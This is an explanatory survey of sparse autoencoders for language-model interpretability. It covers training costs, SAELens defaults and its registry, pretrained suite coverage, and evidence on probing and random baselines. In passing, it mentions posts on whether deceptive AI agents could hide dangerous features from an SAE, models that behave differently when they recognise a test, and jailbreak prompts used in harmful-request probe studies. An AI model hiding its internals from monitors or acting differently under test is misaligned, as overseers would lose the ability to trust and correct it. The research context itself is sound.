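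Because the original latents don't change, their labels stay valid, whereas after full fine-tuning the user would have to check every old label again. Labelling 1,024 new latents costs 20 cents with GPT-4o-mini or about $3 with GPT-4o. However, the method saves little of the language model's compute. Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens per subject, and producing the activations alone would take about a day on an A100.

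Version 6 of SAELens removed its dedicated fine-tuning options along with other old and rarely used settings, so users who want to fine-tune may have to write some of the code themselves.

A pretrained SAE can even be a starting point for training an SAE on a different language model. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a linear mapping, plus a constant offset, between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model. They used it to convert the smaller model's SAE, and starting from the converted weights reduced the compute needed to train the larger model's SAE by up to 50%.

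### Five cases

For someone who wants to steer a Gemma 3 chat model, downloading an SAE is clearly better than training one, because Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs fine-tuned for these models. A 262k-wide SAE for the 4B model is about 5.4 GB. Training one at a layer halfway through the model on 500 million tokens would take about 13 hours on an A100, or $26, and the user would still have to label its features and compare L0 values.

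The best choice may be not to use an SAE. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. A user who can write examples with and without the desired behaviour should first try adding the difference between the two sets' average activations to the model's activations. An SAE is more useful when the user doesn't yet know which concepts to change and wants to search for them. If the model has been fine-tuned further, the user should compare its activations with the original model's and perhaps fine-tune the SAE for a few minutes.

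For a model with no released SAEs, training is the better choice if the research question is about that particular model. Training three 16k-wide BatchTopK SAEs at the same time on 500 million tokens, using activations from halfway through an 8B model, would take about 10 hours on an A100 and cost $21. This gives the user a choice of L0 values, but the estimate doesn't include evaluation and labelling.

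If the model is a fine-tuned or compressed version of one that already has SAEs, it makes sense to test those before training new ones, since a test takes minutes. If the research question is about language models in general, switching to a model with a good set of SAEs is easier still. For a trillion-parameter model, switching may be the only realistic option, because just collecting the activations can take hundreds of GPU-hours.

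Some training makes sense for a specialised medical corpus. If the SAE will process only medical text, the user can train a new one for about $2 in compute at the scale O'Neill and colleagues used. A user who also wants to keep the general latents and their labels is better off adding a small second SAE to the pretrained one. None of these studies compared the two approaches on the same medical text, so a user with a few dollars to spare could try both.

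A pretrained SAE would be the better choice if the concepts of interest are common enough to have latents already. The user can check this quickly by searching Neuronpedia and measuring explained variance on the corpus. If the corpus has only a few thousand tokens, the user will first have to find similar text, as Muhamed and colleagues did.

Someone developing a new SAE training method has to train both the new SAEs and the ones they are compared with, because the two need the same text, number of tokens and L0, and a public SAE rarely matches on all of these. Comparing two methods at six L0 values with three random seeds requires 36 SAEs. Training them at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens, would take about 20 hours on an A100 and cost about $41 if they shared one stream of activations. Running the full set of benchmarks would take another 66 hours on an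 RTX 3090 and cost about $13.

Downloaded SAEs are enough if the method being tested changes an SAE after training. For example, Gupte and colleagues removed a quarter of the weights from the Gemma Scope SAEs and found that the residual stream SAE explained as much variance as before. If someone has published comparison SAEs along with the exact data and settings used to train them, the researcher can train only the new ones and halve the compute.

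The case for downloading is strongest for circuit analysis over every layer, which traces how latents in one layer affect those in later layers. For this work, Google DeepMind recommends the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders that have an extra linear path from input to output. It also suggests using 16k latents instead of 262k for larger models, because the analysis can need a very large amount of compute. Training one 16k-wide SAE per layer for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, at four billion tokens each, would take about 140 hours on an A100, or $280. Covering all three sites in every layer would take about 360 hours, or $720.

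Training the 26 SAEs on only 500 million tokens each would take about 18 hours and cost $35, so a small group could afford to do it for a small model that has no pretrained suite. Checking them would be more work, since the full benchmarks take about two hours per SAE and a bad SAE at any layer could break the chain. Training also makes sense if earlier experiments have narrowed the circuit to two or three layers, or if the model is fine-tuned and only the last layer's SAE fails to transfer.

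## What SAELens defaults and its registry set for the user

Many people train or download their first SAE with SAELens, so they start from choices its maintainers have already made. SAELens had about 18,000 downloads a week in May 2026, according to DepScope's statistics page *sae-lens*, although some were probably automated installs. Strictly, a default is the value the software uses when the user sets nothing. But an example that beginners copy, or the word "legacy" next to an architecture's name, can have much the same effect, so it makes sense to count those as defaults too.

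### From Joseph Bloom's GPT-2 code to version 6

SAELens began as the code Joseph Bloom used to train his 12 GPT-2 SAEs in February 2024. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, he called the codebase "pretty crazy right now" and told readers they could mostly ignore it once they had an SAE. He included a short loader that returned the language model, the SAE and a supply of activations. So from the start, it was easier to study his SAEs than to train new ones.

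piwheels' *sae-lens*, a package index, dates the first packaged version to 6 April 2024. On its project page, SAELens' *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, Bloom wrote that the library would create value mainly by helping people train SAEs "with relatively little expertise". For GPT-2 small he suggested a learning rate of 0.0004 and an L1 coefficient of 0.00008, the values from his February runs, and he advised always switching ghost gradients on. Anthropic published a recipe without ghost gradients that same month, but SAELens kept the option for another 15 months.

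SAELens removed ghost gradients and many other settings in version 6, released on 14 July 2025, because the maintainers had found that so many options confused and intimidated new users. According to the library's migration guide, they expected by then that most people would use SAELens to load SAEs rather than train them.

Version 6 also gave each architecture its own class. The TopK class has a setting for k and none for an L1 coefficient. Previously, k was set in a catch-all field for activation-function options. The other big change separated SAE training from the code that runs language models. The trainer now accepts any source of vectors of the right length, so people can train SAEs on image models or text classifiers, but they have to write their own code to collect the activations. SAELens' example for a GPT-2 classifier of film reviews is well over 100 lines long.

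The library still changes often. DepScope counted 239 versions by May 2026, or about one every three days. According to SAELens' *Releases* (2025), the maintainers added Matryoshka training on 13 October 2025 and changed it five days later to match the dictionary_learning library. Two researchers who trained Matryoshka SAEs that month with identical settings could therefore have run different code, and they could tell only by comparing version numbers.

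### New labels on an old example

In July 2025, SAELens trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty by default, even though its guide described JumpReLU as state of the art. By October, its maintainers had labelled L1, TopK and gated SAEs "legacy" and were recommending BatchTopK or JumpReLU. The table compares the first version's project page with the training guide at two later dates.

| | April 2024 | July 2025 | April 2026 |
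|---|---|---|---|
| First full training example | L1 SAE on GPT-2 small | L1 SAE on a one-layer story model | L1 SAE on a one-layer story model |
| Learning rate | 0.0004 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| L1 coefficient | 0.00008 | 5 | 5 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 5,000 steps | none | none |
| Status of L1 SAEs | the only kind described | the default | legacy |
| Bandwidth in the example for the original JumpReLU loss | no JumpReLU | 0.05 | 0.01 |

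So a beginner who runs the first example in the April 2026 guide still trains a legacy SAE. This is a reasonable choice in that the maintainers of SAELens consider L1 SAEs easy to train and a good starting point for understanding the method, but they describe BatchTopK as easy to train too. The guide to other kinds of models also uses L1 in every worked example, and its readers are unlikely to be beginners.

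To switch the example to BatchTopK, the user replaces `StandardTrainingSAEConfig` with `BatchTopKTrainingSAEConfig`, deletes the two L1 settings and sets k. The line that scales the activations is worth keeping, even though the guide's shorter BatchTopK example omits it, because the maintainers had earlier recommended scaling for all SAEs. Deleting the L1 settings also removes the example's only warm-up, which applied to the L1 penalty, so the user should probably add a learning-rate warm-up to limit dead latents.

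The example also doesn't turn on automatic mixed precision, which runs suitable calculations in 16 bits. According to the same guide, turning it on greatly speeds up training on most modern Nvidia GPUs. The speedup hardly matters for a one-layer model, but someone who adapts the example to a larger model could pay for many unnecessary GPU hours.

The same beginner would have gotten a TopK SAE from EleutherAI's library, whose developers don't plan to support L1 because they consider TopK better in every respect. SAELens now labels both L1 and TopK legacy.

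### Numbers people inherit

If a user trains a TopK or BatchTopK SAE without setting k, SAELens uses 100, whatever the model, layer or width. That is 2.4% of the latents in a 4,096-wide SAE but 0.15% in a 65,536-wide one. It falls within the range of 50 to 150 that Karvonen's team suggested for L0, so it is a sensible first guess for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. It may be high for GPT-2 small, since Bloom's SAEs for that model, which he judged good, had L0 values from 12 in the first layer to 71 in the tenth. A shared default makes it easier to compare SAEs from different people, but nobody has checked that 100 suits the user's model.

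Before version 6, SAELens used a default JumpReLU bandwidth of 0.001, copied from Google. That value is nearly 50 times too narrow for Gemma 2 2B under the scaling that SAELens recommends. The maintainers raised the default to 0.05 in version 6 to make the thresholds respond more during training, which almost exactly corrects the mismatch. The guide's newer example uses 0.01, so users who copy it get a narrower bandwidth again and may need more tokens.

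Old L1 coefficients are even less usable now. The coefficient rose from 0.00008 to 5, but the two values can't be compared directly because the loss changed too. For instance, the newer example scales the activations first. In 2026, Nous Research's instructions for AI agents on using SAELens still gave the 2024 learning rate and L1 coefficient for GPT-2 small, together with options that version 6 had removed. Those options would probably stop the program with an error. An agent that deleted them but kept the coefficient could then train an SAE with almost no pressure towards sparsity and see no further error.

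The maintainers warn that the defaults may not be optimal for real SAEs. They advise users to find a published SAE trained with SAELens and copy the values in its `cfg.json`, which records its training settings. This is good advice if the published SAE has the same architecture as the user's and was trained on a similar model. But their linked example is Bloom's L1 SAE for the first-generation Gemma 2B. He wrote on the download page, *Gemma 2b Residual Stream SAEs*, that nobody had studied these SAEs extensively. The July 2025 guide also linked to the settings of a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B, but that link was gone by October, just as the maintainers began to recommend JumpReLU over L1.

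### The registry and its canonical entries

In April 2024, users loading one of Bloom's SAEs had to give a file name, such as `final_sparse_autoencoder_gpt2-small_blocks.8.hook_resid_pre_24576.pt`, and the name of a repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The registry replaced these with the release name `gpt2-small-res-jb` and the location in the model, `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`. The registry is one text file, `pretrained_saes.yaml`, that matches each release name with a repository and lists the SAEs in it.

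The names also work as citations. For example, *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, a 2025 paper on measuring bias through a model's internal concepts, has a settings table that gives a release name and an SAE name for each of three language models. That is almost all another researcher needs to download the same weights.

Two of those three SAEs have "canonical" in their names. Gemma Scope has several SAEs with different L0s for each site and width. When the maintainers of SAELens added the suite in August 2024, they also created canonical entries, each of which points to one of these SAEs. This spares newcomers a choice they may not know how to make. But neither the name nor the bias paper's table gives the L0, so a reader has to look it up to know how sparse the SAEs are. A user who suspects that a low L0 has mixed concepts together can check by loading the SAEs with neighbouring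 L0s from the full list and comparing them.

A canonical entry has also become the first SAE that many users see. In May 2025, the first example on SAELens' front page that loaded an SAE used layer 8 of GPT-2 small. By April 2026, it used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and the canonical L0. Anyone who copies the example gets its model, site, width and L0 without choosing them.

Gemma Scope 2 names are more informative because they include an L0 level of small (10–20), medium (30–60) or large (60–150). The example on the download page for the 4B chat model uses an SAE with 16,384 latents and a small L0, although McDougall and colleagues recommend 64k or 256k latents and a medium L0 on the same page. A user who corrects only the example's layer number will get a much narrower and sparser SAE than they recommend.

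### SAEs from other libraries

The registry also covers SAEs trained with other software. A loader for each format renames the weights and converts the settings, so the user can call the same `encode` and `decode` functions as for any other SAE. In October 2025, the maintainers added loaders for Goodfire's Llama SAEs and for Temporal SAEs, a newer design. Users can also write their own loaders, and the maintainers invite them to contribute these to the library.

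Conversion can go wrong without producing an error. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) tested whether editing a few latents changes a model's safety behaviour without side effects. The paper found that SAELens 6.44.2 didn't automatically apply the activation scaling stored with Llama Scope, so it used its own code to scale activations to an expected length of √d (64 for this model) and apply a threshold of 0.3555.

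This is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' description, in which the finished weights already account for the scaling. A user can check whether the downloaded weights need the scaling by measuring L0 with and without it and comparing both results with the published value.

All users share one registry file, so an error in an entry affects everyone who loads it until they update to a corrected version. The maintainers have corrected file paths for Gemma 2 and layer numbers for the Llama Temporal SAEs. In September 2025 they fixed the conversion of TopK SAEs trained with older versions of SAELens, according to the SAELens (2025) release notes. Researchers who started a project before such a fix may need to redo their results.

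An SAE trained with SAELens and uploaded to Hugging Face doesn't need a registry entry. To load it, the user gives the repository's name as the release, along with the SAE's path within the repository. Creators who didn't train with SAELens can package their weights in the same format. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by dams2005, does this for a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. Anyone can upload such a repository, so a successful download doesn't show that the SAE is good.

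### Coverage in late 2026

Models from Google and Meta have the best coverage. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* added SAEs for the largest Llama model in the table, but for only one layer.

| Language model | Available SAEs | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Bloom's SAEs for the residual stream at every layer, and OpenAI's TopK SAEs | Bloom's have one width and one L0 per layer |
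| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Three sites in every layer | The full range of widths exists at only three layers of each model |
| Gemma 2 27B | Selected layers | Most layers |
| Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Three sites in every layer, for base and chat models | The widest choice of widths and L0 values covers only four layers |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three sites in every layer, plus Goodfire's SAE at layer 19 | The full suite has only one L0 |
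| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire's SAE at layer 50 | All other layers |

According to Karvonen and colleagues, the full range of SAE widths is available only at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. Anyone studying how width affects an SAE has to work at one of these layers or train the missing SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on only one Gemma 2 chat model, the 9B.

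Smaller groups have filled some of the gaps. In 2025, researchers in the MATS fellowship used leftover compute to train Matryoshka SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 1B. Users can load them under names such as `gemma-2-2b-res-matryoshka-dc`. They cover every layer of the two Gemma 2 models except the last. Each SAE has 32,768 latents and was trained on 750 million tokens, with an L0 of 40 for Gemma 2 2B and 60 for Gemma 2 9B. Based on operation count, training the 25 standard SAEs for Gemma 2 2B would take roughly 65 hours on an A100 and cost about $130, if they shared activations.

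The inner levels of these SAEs start at just 128 latents, despite the risk of hedging. The researchers chose this size to make a model's most general concepts easier to study, and said they hadn't tuned the settings much. The SAEs are useful for exploring broad concepts such as parts of speech, but a claim about one narrow-level latent needs checking against another SAE.

For Qwen, the largest addition is Alibaba's Qwen-Scope. *Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists 14 groups of SAEs for five dense models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the suite for developers as well as researchers. Developers could use it, for example, to train a model to repeat itself less or to stop switching languages unexpectedly.

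SAELens may not be able to load the suite even though it is on Hugging Face, so a user should check the registry first and allow time to write a loader if the suite has no entry. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page lets visitors browse latents in Qwen3.5 2B, but they can't yet enter their own text to see which ones activate.

Qwen-Scope doesn't include Qwen3.5 4B. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* reports that neither SAELens nor TransformerLens supported that model, so the project collected activations with ordinary hooks. Its SAE has 40,960 latents and a k of 128, but covers only one layer. Another individual project, *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, aims to cover the residual stream at every layer of a small Gemma 4 chat model, with 49,152 latents per layer. Its page lacks the metadata that Hugging Face uses for tags, so a search for SAELens-compatible repositories would probably miss it.

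Individuals may have to do more of this work for newer models. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, it said it had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, so some new generations of Gemma may not get a comparable suite.

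## Whether pretrained SAEs changed what newcomers work on

Pretrained SAEs clearly save work for the people who use them. It is harder to show that they changed which projects newcomers to interpretability take on. That claim depends on four premises:

1. The cost of training SAEs kept newcomers from some projects.
2. Downloads removed that cost.
3. Newcomers then took up those projects.
4. They would not have done so without the downloads.

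There is good evidence that training costs ruled out the largest projects, and some evidence that newcomers now work with downloaded SAEs. There is much less evidence about what newcomers would have worked on without them.

### Which projects were out of reach

In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that the high cost of training a comprehensive suite limited SAE research outside industry. That was true of suites as large as theirs, Gemma Scope. Renting A100s at $2 an hour for all of its training would cost about $280,000, not counting storage, and few university groups could pay that.

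Almost anyone could afford to train SAEs on GPT-2 small, since Joseph Bloom's set of 12 cost about $18 in computing. Bloom, a former computational biologist, trained them while in MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety research.

Many projects fall between these extremes. Karne's single-author study of labels in Serbian used an SAE at each of the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. Training those SAEs on four billion tokens would take about 1,000 hours on an A100 and cost roughly $2,100. Training them all at once would take about 175 GB of memory, so a single GPU wouldn't be enough. A university lab could afford this, but a student would need a good reason to spend that much on a first project.

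SAEs were hard to train as well as expensive, according to Lieberum's team, and Bloom's experience supports this. Besides the bug in his ghost gradients, he had calculated explained variance slightly wrongly because he didn't subtract the mean activation. A reader found this error while trying to reproduce his results. A newcomer working alone could easily miss such mistakes.

Two of the best-known SAE projects of 2024 used GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights aren't public, so outsiders couldn't build on them directly, whatever their budget. According to Lieberum and colleagues, most other work on modern models covered the residual stream at a single layer. Most newcomers therefore couldn't do circuit analysis across a whole modern model, though they could train one SAE on a small open model.

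### What downloading replaced

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope to study probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. One of the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B had a million latents. Training it on as many tokens as Lieberum's team used would take about 79 days on an A100 and cost $3,800. Downloading it let them focus on collecting 113 datasets and comparing methods.

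Pretrained SAEs help less with questions about training itself. Sun and colleagues used Gemma Scope to survey dense latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and took activation rates from Neuronpedia. But to test where dense latents come from, they needed SAEs trained on altered activations, which no public suite includes.

They trained these SAEs at one layer and two widths, on a billion tokens, which would take roughly a day on an A100. Downloading had replaced the demanding part of the project, and a small group could manage the training that remained.

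### What newcomers took up

Courses provide the clearest evidence that newcomers use pretrained SAEs. ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, publishes free notebooks in which learners load pretrained SAEs with SAELens, rebuild the dashboards that describe latents, and search for latents involved in a known circuit before they train an SAE. In December 2025, Google DeepMind said ARENA would replace the Gemma Scope SAEs in the course with ones from Gemma Scope 2, so one company's release affects which models many beginners practise on.

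By 2025, experienced researchers were similarly advising beginners to learn to write code that uses an SAE and not to worry about training one.

What people learn in a course isn't necessarily what they go on to research. Bloom's post offers some evidence about research because it suggested three starter projects:

- find latents that tend to fire together, and work out why
- find latents in neighbouring layers that track the same thing
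- find cases where a latent's dashboard is misleading

None of these requires training an SAE. A December 2024 forum post about latents that fire together linked to Bloom's, so at least one project closely matched his list. Karne's study is close to the last suggestion, but it tests written labels, and there is no sign that the idea came from Bloom.

By the end of February 2025, 19 other posts had linked to Bloom's. Their subjects include errors in SAE reconstructions, latents for refusal, and whether deceptive AI agents could hide dangerous features from an SAE. This shows the release attracted attention well beyond its own team, but a link doesn't mean the writer used the SAEs. One of the posts is about the human brain, and another explains how to train an SAE in under 30 minutes.

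Download counts don't settle the question either, because SAELens's total doesn't separate newcomers from experienced researchers, or people who load SAEs from people who train them.

Some papers give availability as a reason for their choices. Karne writes that open suites such as Gemma Scope 2 have made this kind of work practical at scale. Kantamneni's team chose the SAE for one experiment because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents.

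It is less clear that newcomers wrote these papers. Kantamneni's co-authors included Joshua Engels, a MATS fellow who had already co-written the 2024 paper on Switch SAEs, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who had helped create Gemma Scope. Papers rarely describe their authors' experience, so the evidence that newcomers took up more ambitious projects is suggestive at best.

### What they might have done anyway

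Google released Gemma 2 2B on the same day as its Gemma Scope SAEs, so it is hard to tell whether later interest in the model came from the SAEs or from the model itself. Gemma 2 2B was small enough for one consumer graphics card and much more capable than GPT-2 small, so newcomers might have chosen it even if they'd had to train their own SAEs.

Free notebooks and better libraries also made interpretability easier to learn during the same period. More recently, coding agents have made training code easier to write. Nous Research's SAELens instructions for agents cover both training and loading. If an agent can set up a training run, a newcomer has less need to download a pretrained SAE, although someone still has to notice when the run goes wrong.

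Mentors may influence what newcomers work on even more than the availability of pretrained SAEs does. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda has mentored about 50 alumni of the programme. If a mentor with that many students is enthusiastic about SAEs, many newcomers will work on SAEs whether they download them or train their own.

MATS says that he has also become more pessimistic since mid-2024 about ambitious attempts to understand models, and that he now does less basic science. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says his team spent most of 2024 on SAEs. He contrasts this with a later project on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The method that worked there was subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another, which doesn't require an SAE.

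The supply of pretrained SAEs grew sharply in late 2025 and 2026, which offers a way to test the claim. If newcomers still started fewer SAE projects, mentors' advice and the general mood of the field probably influence them more than training costs do. A good start would be to count MATS participants' projects by year and by whether they trained or downloaded their SAEs. It would be even better to ask participants which projects they considered and dropped, since those projects don't result in papers.

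Comparing layers within one model could also help, because it holds the model's popularity constant. Gemma Scope has its widest range of SAEs at layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B. If availability drives people's choices, those who download SAEs should study these layers more often than those who train their own.

Even this test has a problem, because a public suite can influence people who never download it if they want results that others can compare with existing work. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained all their own SAEs but still used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, and they chose layer 12 to follow an earlier paper. However, layer 12 is also close to the middle of the model, where many researchers would look anyway.

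Pretrained SAEs probably made the most difference to projects that cover many layers or use very wide SAEs, since few newcomers could have trained those SAEs themselves. They probably mattered less to projects that needed one SAE on a small model, where downloading it saved some days of work and a few dollars.

### Clustering on the covered models

If newcomers choose models that already have SAEs, the field may learn much more about those few models than about the rest. The table shows the models and SAEs in five recent works.

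| Work | Language models | Source of the SAEs | Choice influenced by earlier releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Downloaded | One SAE chosen for its labels |
| Sun and colleagues | Mainly Gemma 2 2B | Downloaded for the survey, trained for one experiment | Activation rates taken from Neuronpedia |
| Karne | Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B | Downloaded | Labels tested at only 4 of 62 layers |
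| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | Trained | Layer 12 chosen to match an earlier paper |
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Gemma Scope, fine-tuned on chats | Built on the team's own earlier release |

All five use a Gemma model, and four of them use Gemma 2. The sample is far from representative, but it fits the concern. Coding agents could add to the clustering. Nous Research's instructions list only two pretrained SAE releases, for GPT-2 small and the first-generation Gemma 2B, and leave the user to search for anything newer.

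Clustering also has advantages. When many people study the same SAEs, they can check one another's results latent by latent. Repeating a study on a second suite also takes little extra work. Karne found broadly the same pattern of overlap between languages on Llama 3.1 8B as on Gemma, using SAEs that another team had trained by a different method. The result is therefore less likely to come from a peculiarity of Gemma Scope 2.

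A more serious problem is that everyone who loads the same SAEs inherits the same flaws. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe one in the original Gemma Scope. The team trained SAEs on the chat model's activations, but used ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, so the training data included none of the model's own replies. The team later suspected that the SAEs had missed concepts specific to chat, and fine-tuning them on real conversations improved the results. Anyone who had used the original SAEs to study chat behaviour could have blamed SAEs in general for a problem with the training text.

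### Where simpler methods did better

Smith and colleagues found this flaw while testing whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's safety training), then tested them on different prompts with new jailbreaks. They expected SAEs to do well here because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

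An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activation, was nearly perfect even on new jailbreaks. A probe with a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. These did worse on the new prompts too, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the information needed to recognise harmful intent and that choosing better latents wouldn't recover it.

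Kantamneni's team tested the same idea much more broadly, on 113 datasets. For each dataset, they picked the probe that did best on validation data, once from five ordinary methods and once from the same five plus SAE probes. If SAEs add something useful, the larger set should improve test results. With plenty of training data, the SAE probe did best on validation data for 14 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly.

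SAE probes didn't help on average with scarce or unbalanced data either. Ordinary probes also did better in a direct comparison on mislabelled data. On eight datasets where the test text differed from the training text, the SAE probe often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. One of these tasks was to recognise the phrase "living room" in English and then in other languages. One of the SAE probe's eight latents was for an unrelated concept, materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the result slightly.

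That comparison used only one SAE, the one with labels on Neuronpedia, so another might have done better. But the broader tests used three widths, and the team chose the SAEs with the highest available L0 because those made the best probes. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team found a stronger baseline. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, which makes it less likely that they set up the tests unfairly against SAEs.

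Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority in 2025 because of these and other negative results. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and speculated that the field had over-invested in them, though they didn't call them useless. For newcomers, an SAE project can therefore take little compute and engineering work and still be a poor use of time. Experienced researchers changed their advice accordingly, and by late 2025 they were warning beginners against projects whose only motivation was to try SAEs on a new task.

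The team saw value in finding ways to train SAEs with far fewer resources, even at some loss of quality. If an SAE is just one practical tool among several, a rough one may be good enough, and it becomes harder to justify using so many resources up front.

### Trained SAEs against random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues raised a more basic doubt about whether good scores show that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They first tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts, about 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. When all concepts were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 concepts, while TopK recovered nearly all of them. When some concepts were much rarer than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs only 7% to 9%.

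They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three kinds of restricted SAE:

- **Frozen decoder:** every latent's direction stays at its random starting value, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, while the thresholds and decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

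The table shows some of the results at L0 values of 160 or 225. The description score comes from detection scoring. Guessing would score 0.5 on this measure and on probing.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Description score (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | | |
| Probing with one latent (BatchTopK) | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.65 |
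| Editing one fact but not others (BatchTopK) | 0.72 | 0.73 | about 0.6 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen SAEs come close to the trained ones on every measure reported for them here, but they are less random than their name suggests because they can still learn a lot. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts perpendicular to a concept can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

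The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they do clearly worse on explained variance and on editing facts, so those two measures pick up some of what training adds. One-latent probing picks up very little of it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and explicitly not of SAEs themselves.

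Someone who downloads an SAE still needs to test a latent for its intended use, even if the SAE has good published scores and the latent has a sensible label. One such test is whether suppressing the latent changes the model's behaviour as expected.

### Whether cheap access helped to expose the problems

One reply to these objections is that public SAEs allowed people outside the large companies to discover the SAEs' flaws. For example, Karne, a single researcher at a university, could show that labels fail on Serbian text because the SAEs, the labels and the language model were all public. Karne deliberately used the same tools that other people rely on, so a privately trained SAE would have been less useful even if it had been free.

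The reply is weaker for some of the other results. Kantamneni's team used downloaded SAEs, but had help from two of Gemma Scope's creators. Smith's team works at Google DeepMind and was testing its own SAEs.

Korznikov's team worked outside the large companies but had to train its own SAEs, because it needed to control how each one was initialized and which parts were trained. Each SAE took about 12 hours on a single A100. Training three architectures in four versions at five L0 values would take about 720 A100-hours and cost $1,440 for one layer. Paulo and Belrose also had to train new SAEs to compare random seeds.

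Pretrained SAEs help outsiders find problems with particular SAEs and their labels, but finding problems with the training method usually requires training new ones. If newcomers stopped learning to train SAEs, fewer people would be able to find problems with the method.

### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

Another reply is that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) separates tasks where the researcher already knows the concept from tasks where the aim is to find one. Detecting harmful requests is a task of the first kind. The researcher can collect labelled examples and train a linear probe on them. The probe unsurprisingly beats an SAE, whose latents were learned without information about which concept to detect.

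Researchers must choose a concept before they can train a probe for it, but they can look through an SAE's latents without one in mind. For example, Sun and colleagues found latents near the end of Gemma 2 2B that affect groups of tokens with the same first letter. Of the 100 tokens that one latent affected most, 98 began with R. They also found pairs of dense latents that point in nearly opposite directions, with each pair tracking a single quantity as it rises and falls.

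SAEs also helped Smith's team debug its data. They showed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, so a probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. The team fixed the formatting before comparing the methods, so the linear probes benefited from a correction that the SAEs had prompted.

This is encouraging, but discovery tasks need strong baselines too. Kantamneni's team also found that SAEs could reveal accidental patterns and poor-quality labels in datasets, but got similar results with simpler methods. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found their formatting problem without SAEs, given more time. The evidence for discovery is more promising than for detection, but it comes more from examples than from controlled comparisons.

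A pretrained suite is most useful to a newcomer for discovery. Someone who doesn't know what to look for can search many layers and thousands of existing labels in an afternoon, and a linear probe is no substitute for that. But the random baselines show that a latent can have a convincing description even when training has barely shaped its direction. A newcomer who finds an interesting latent this way therefore has only a hypothesis, and testing it may take much longer than finding the latent did.
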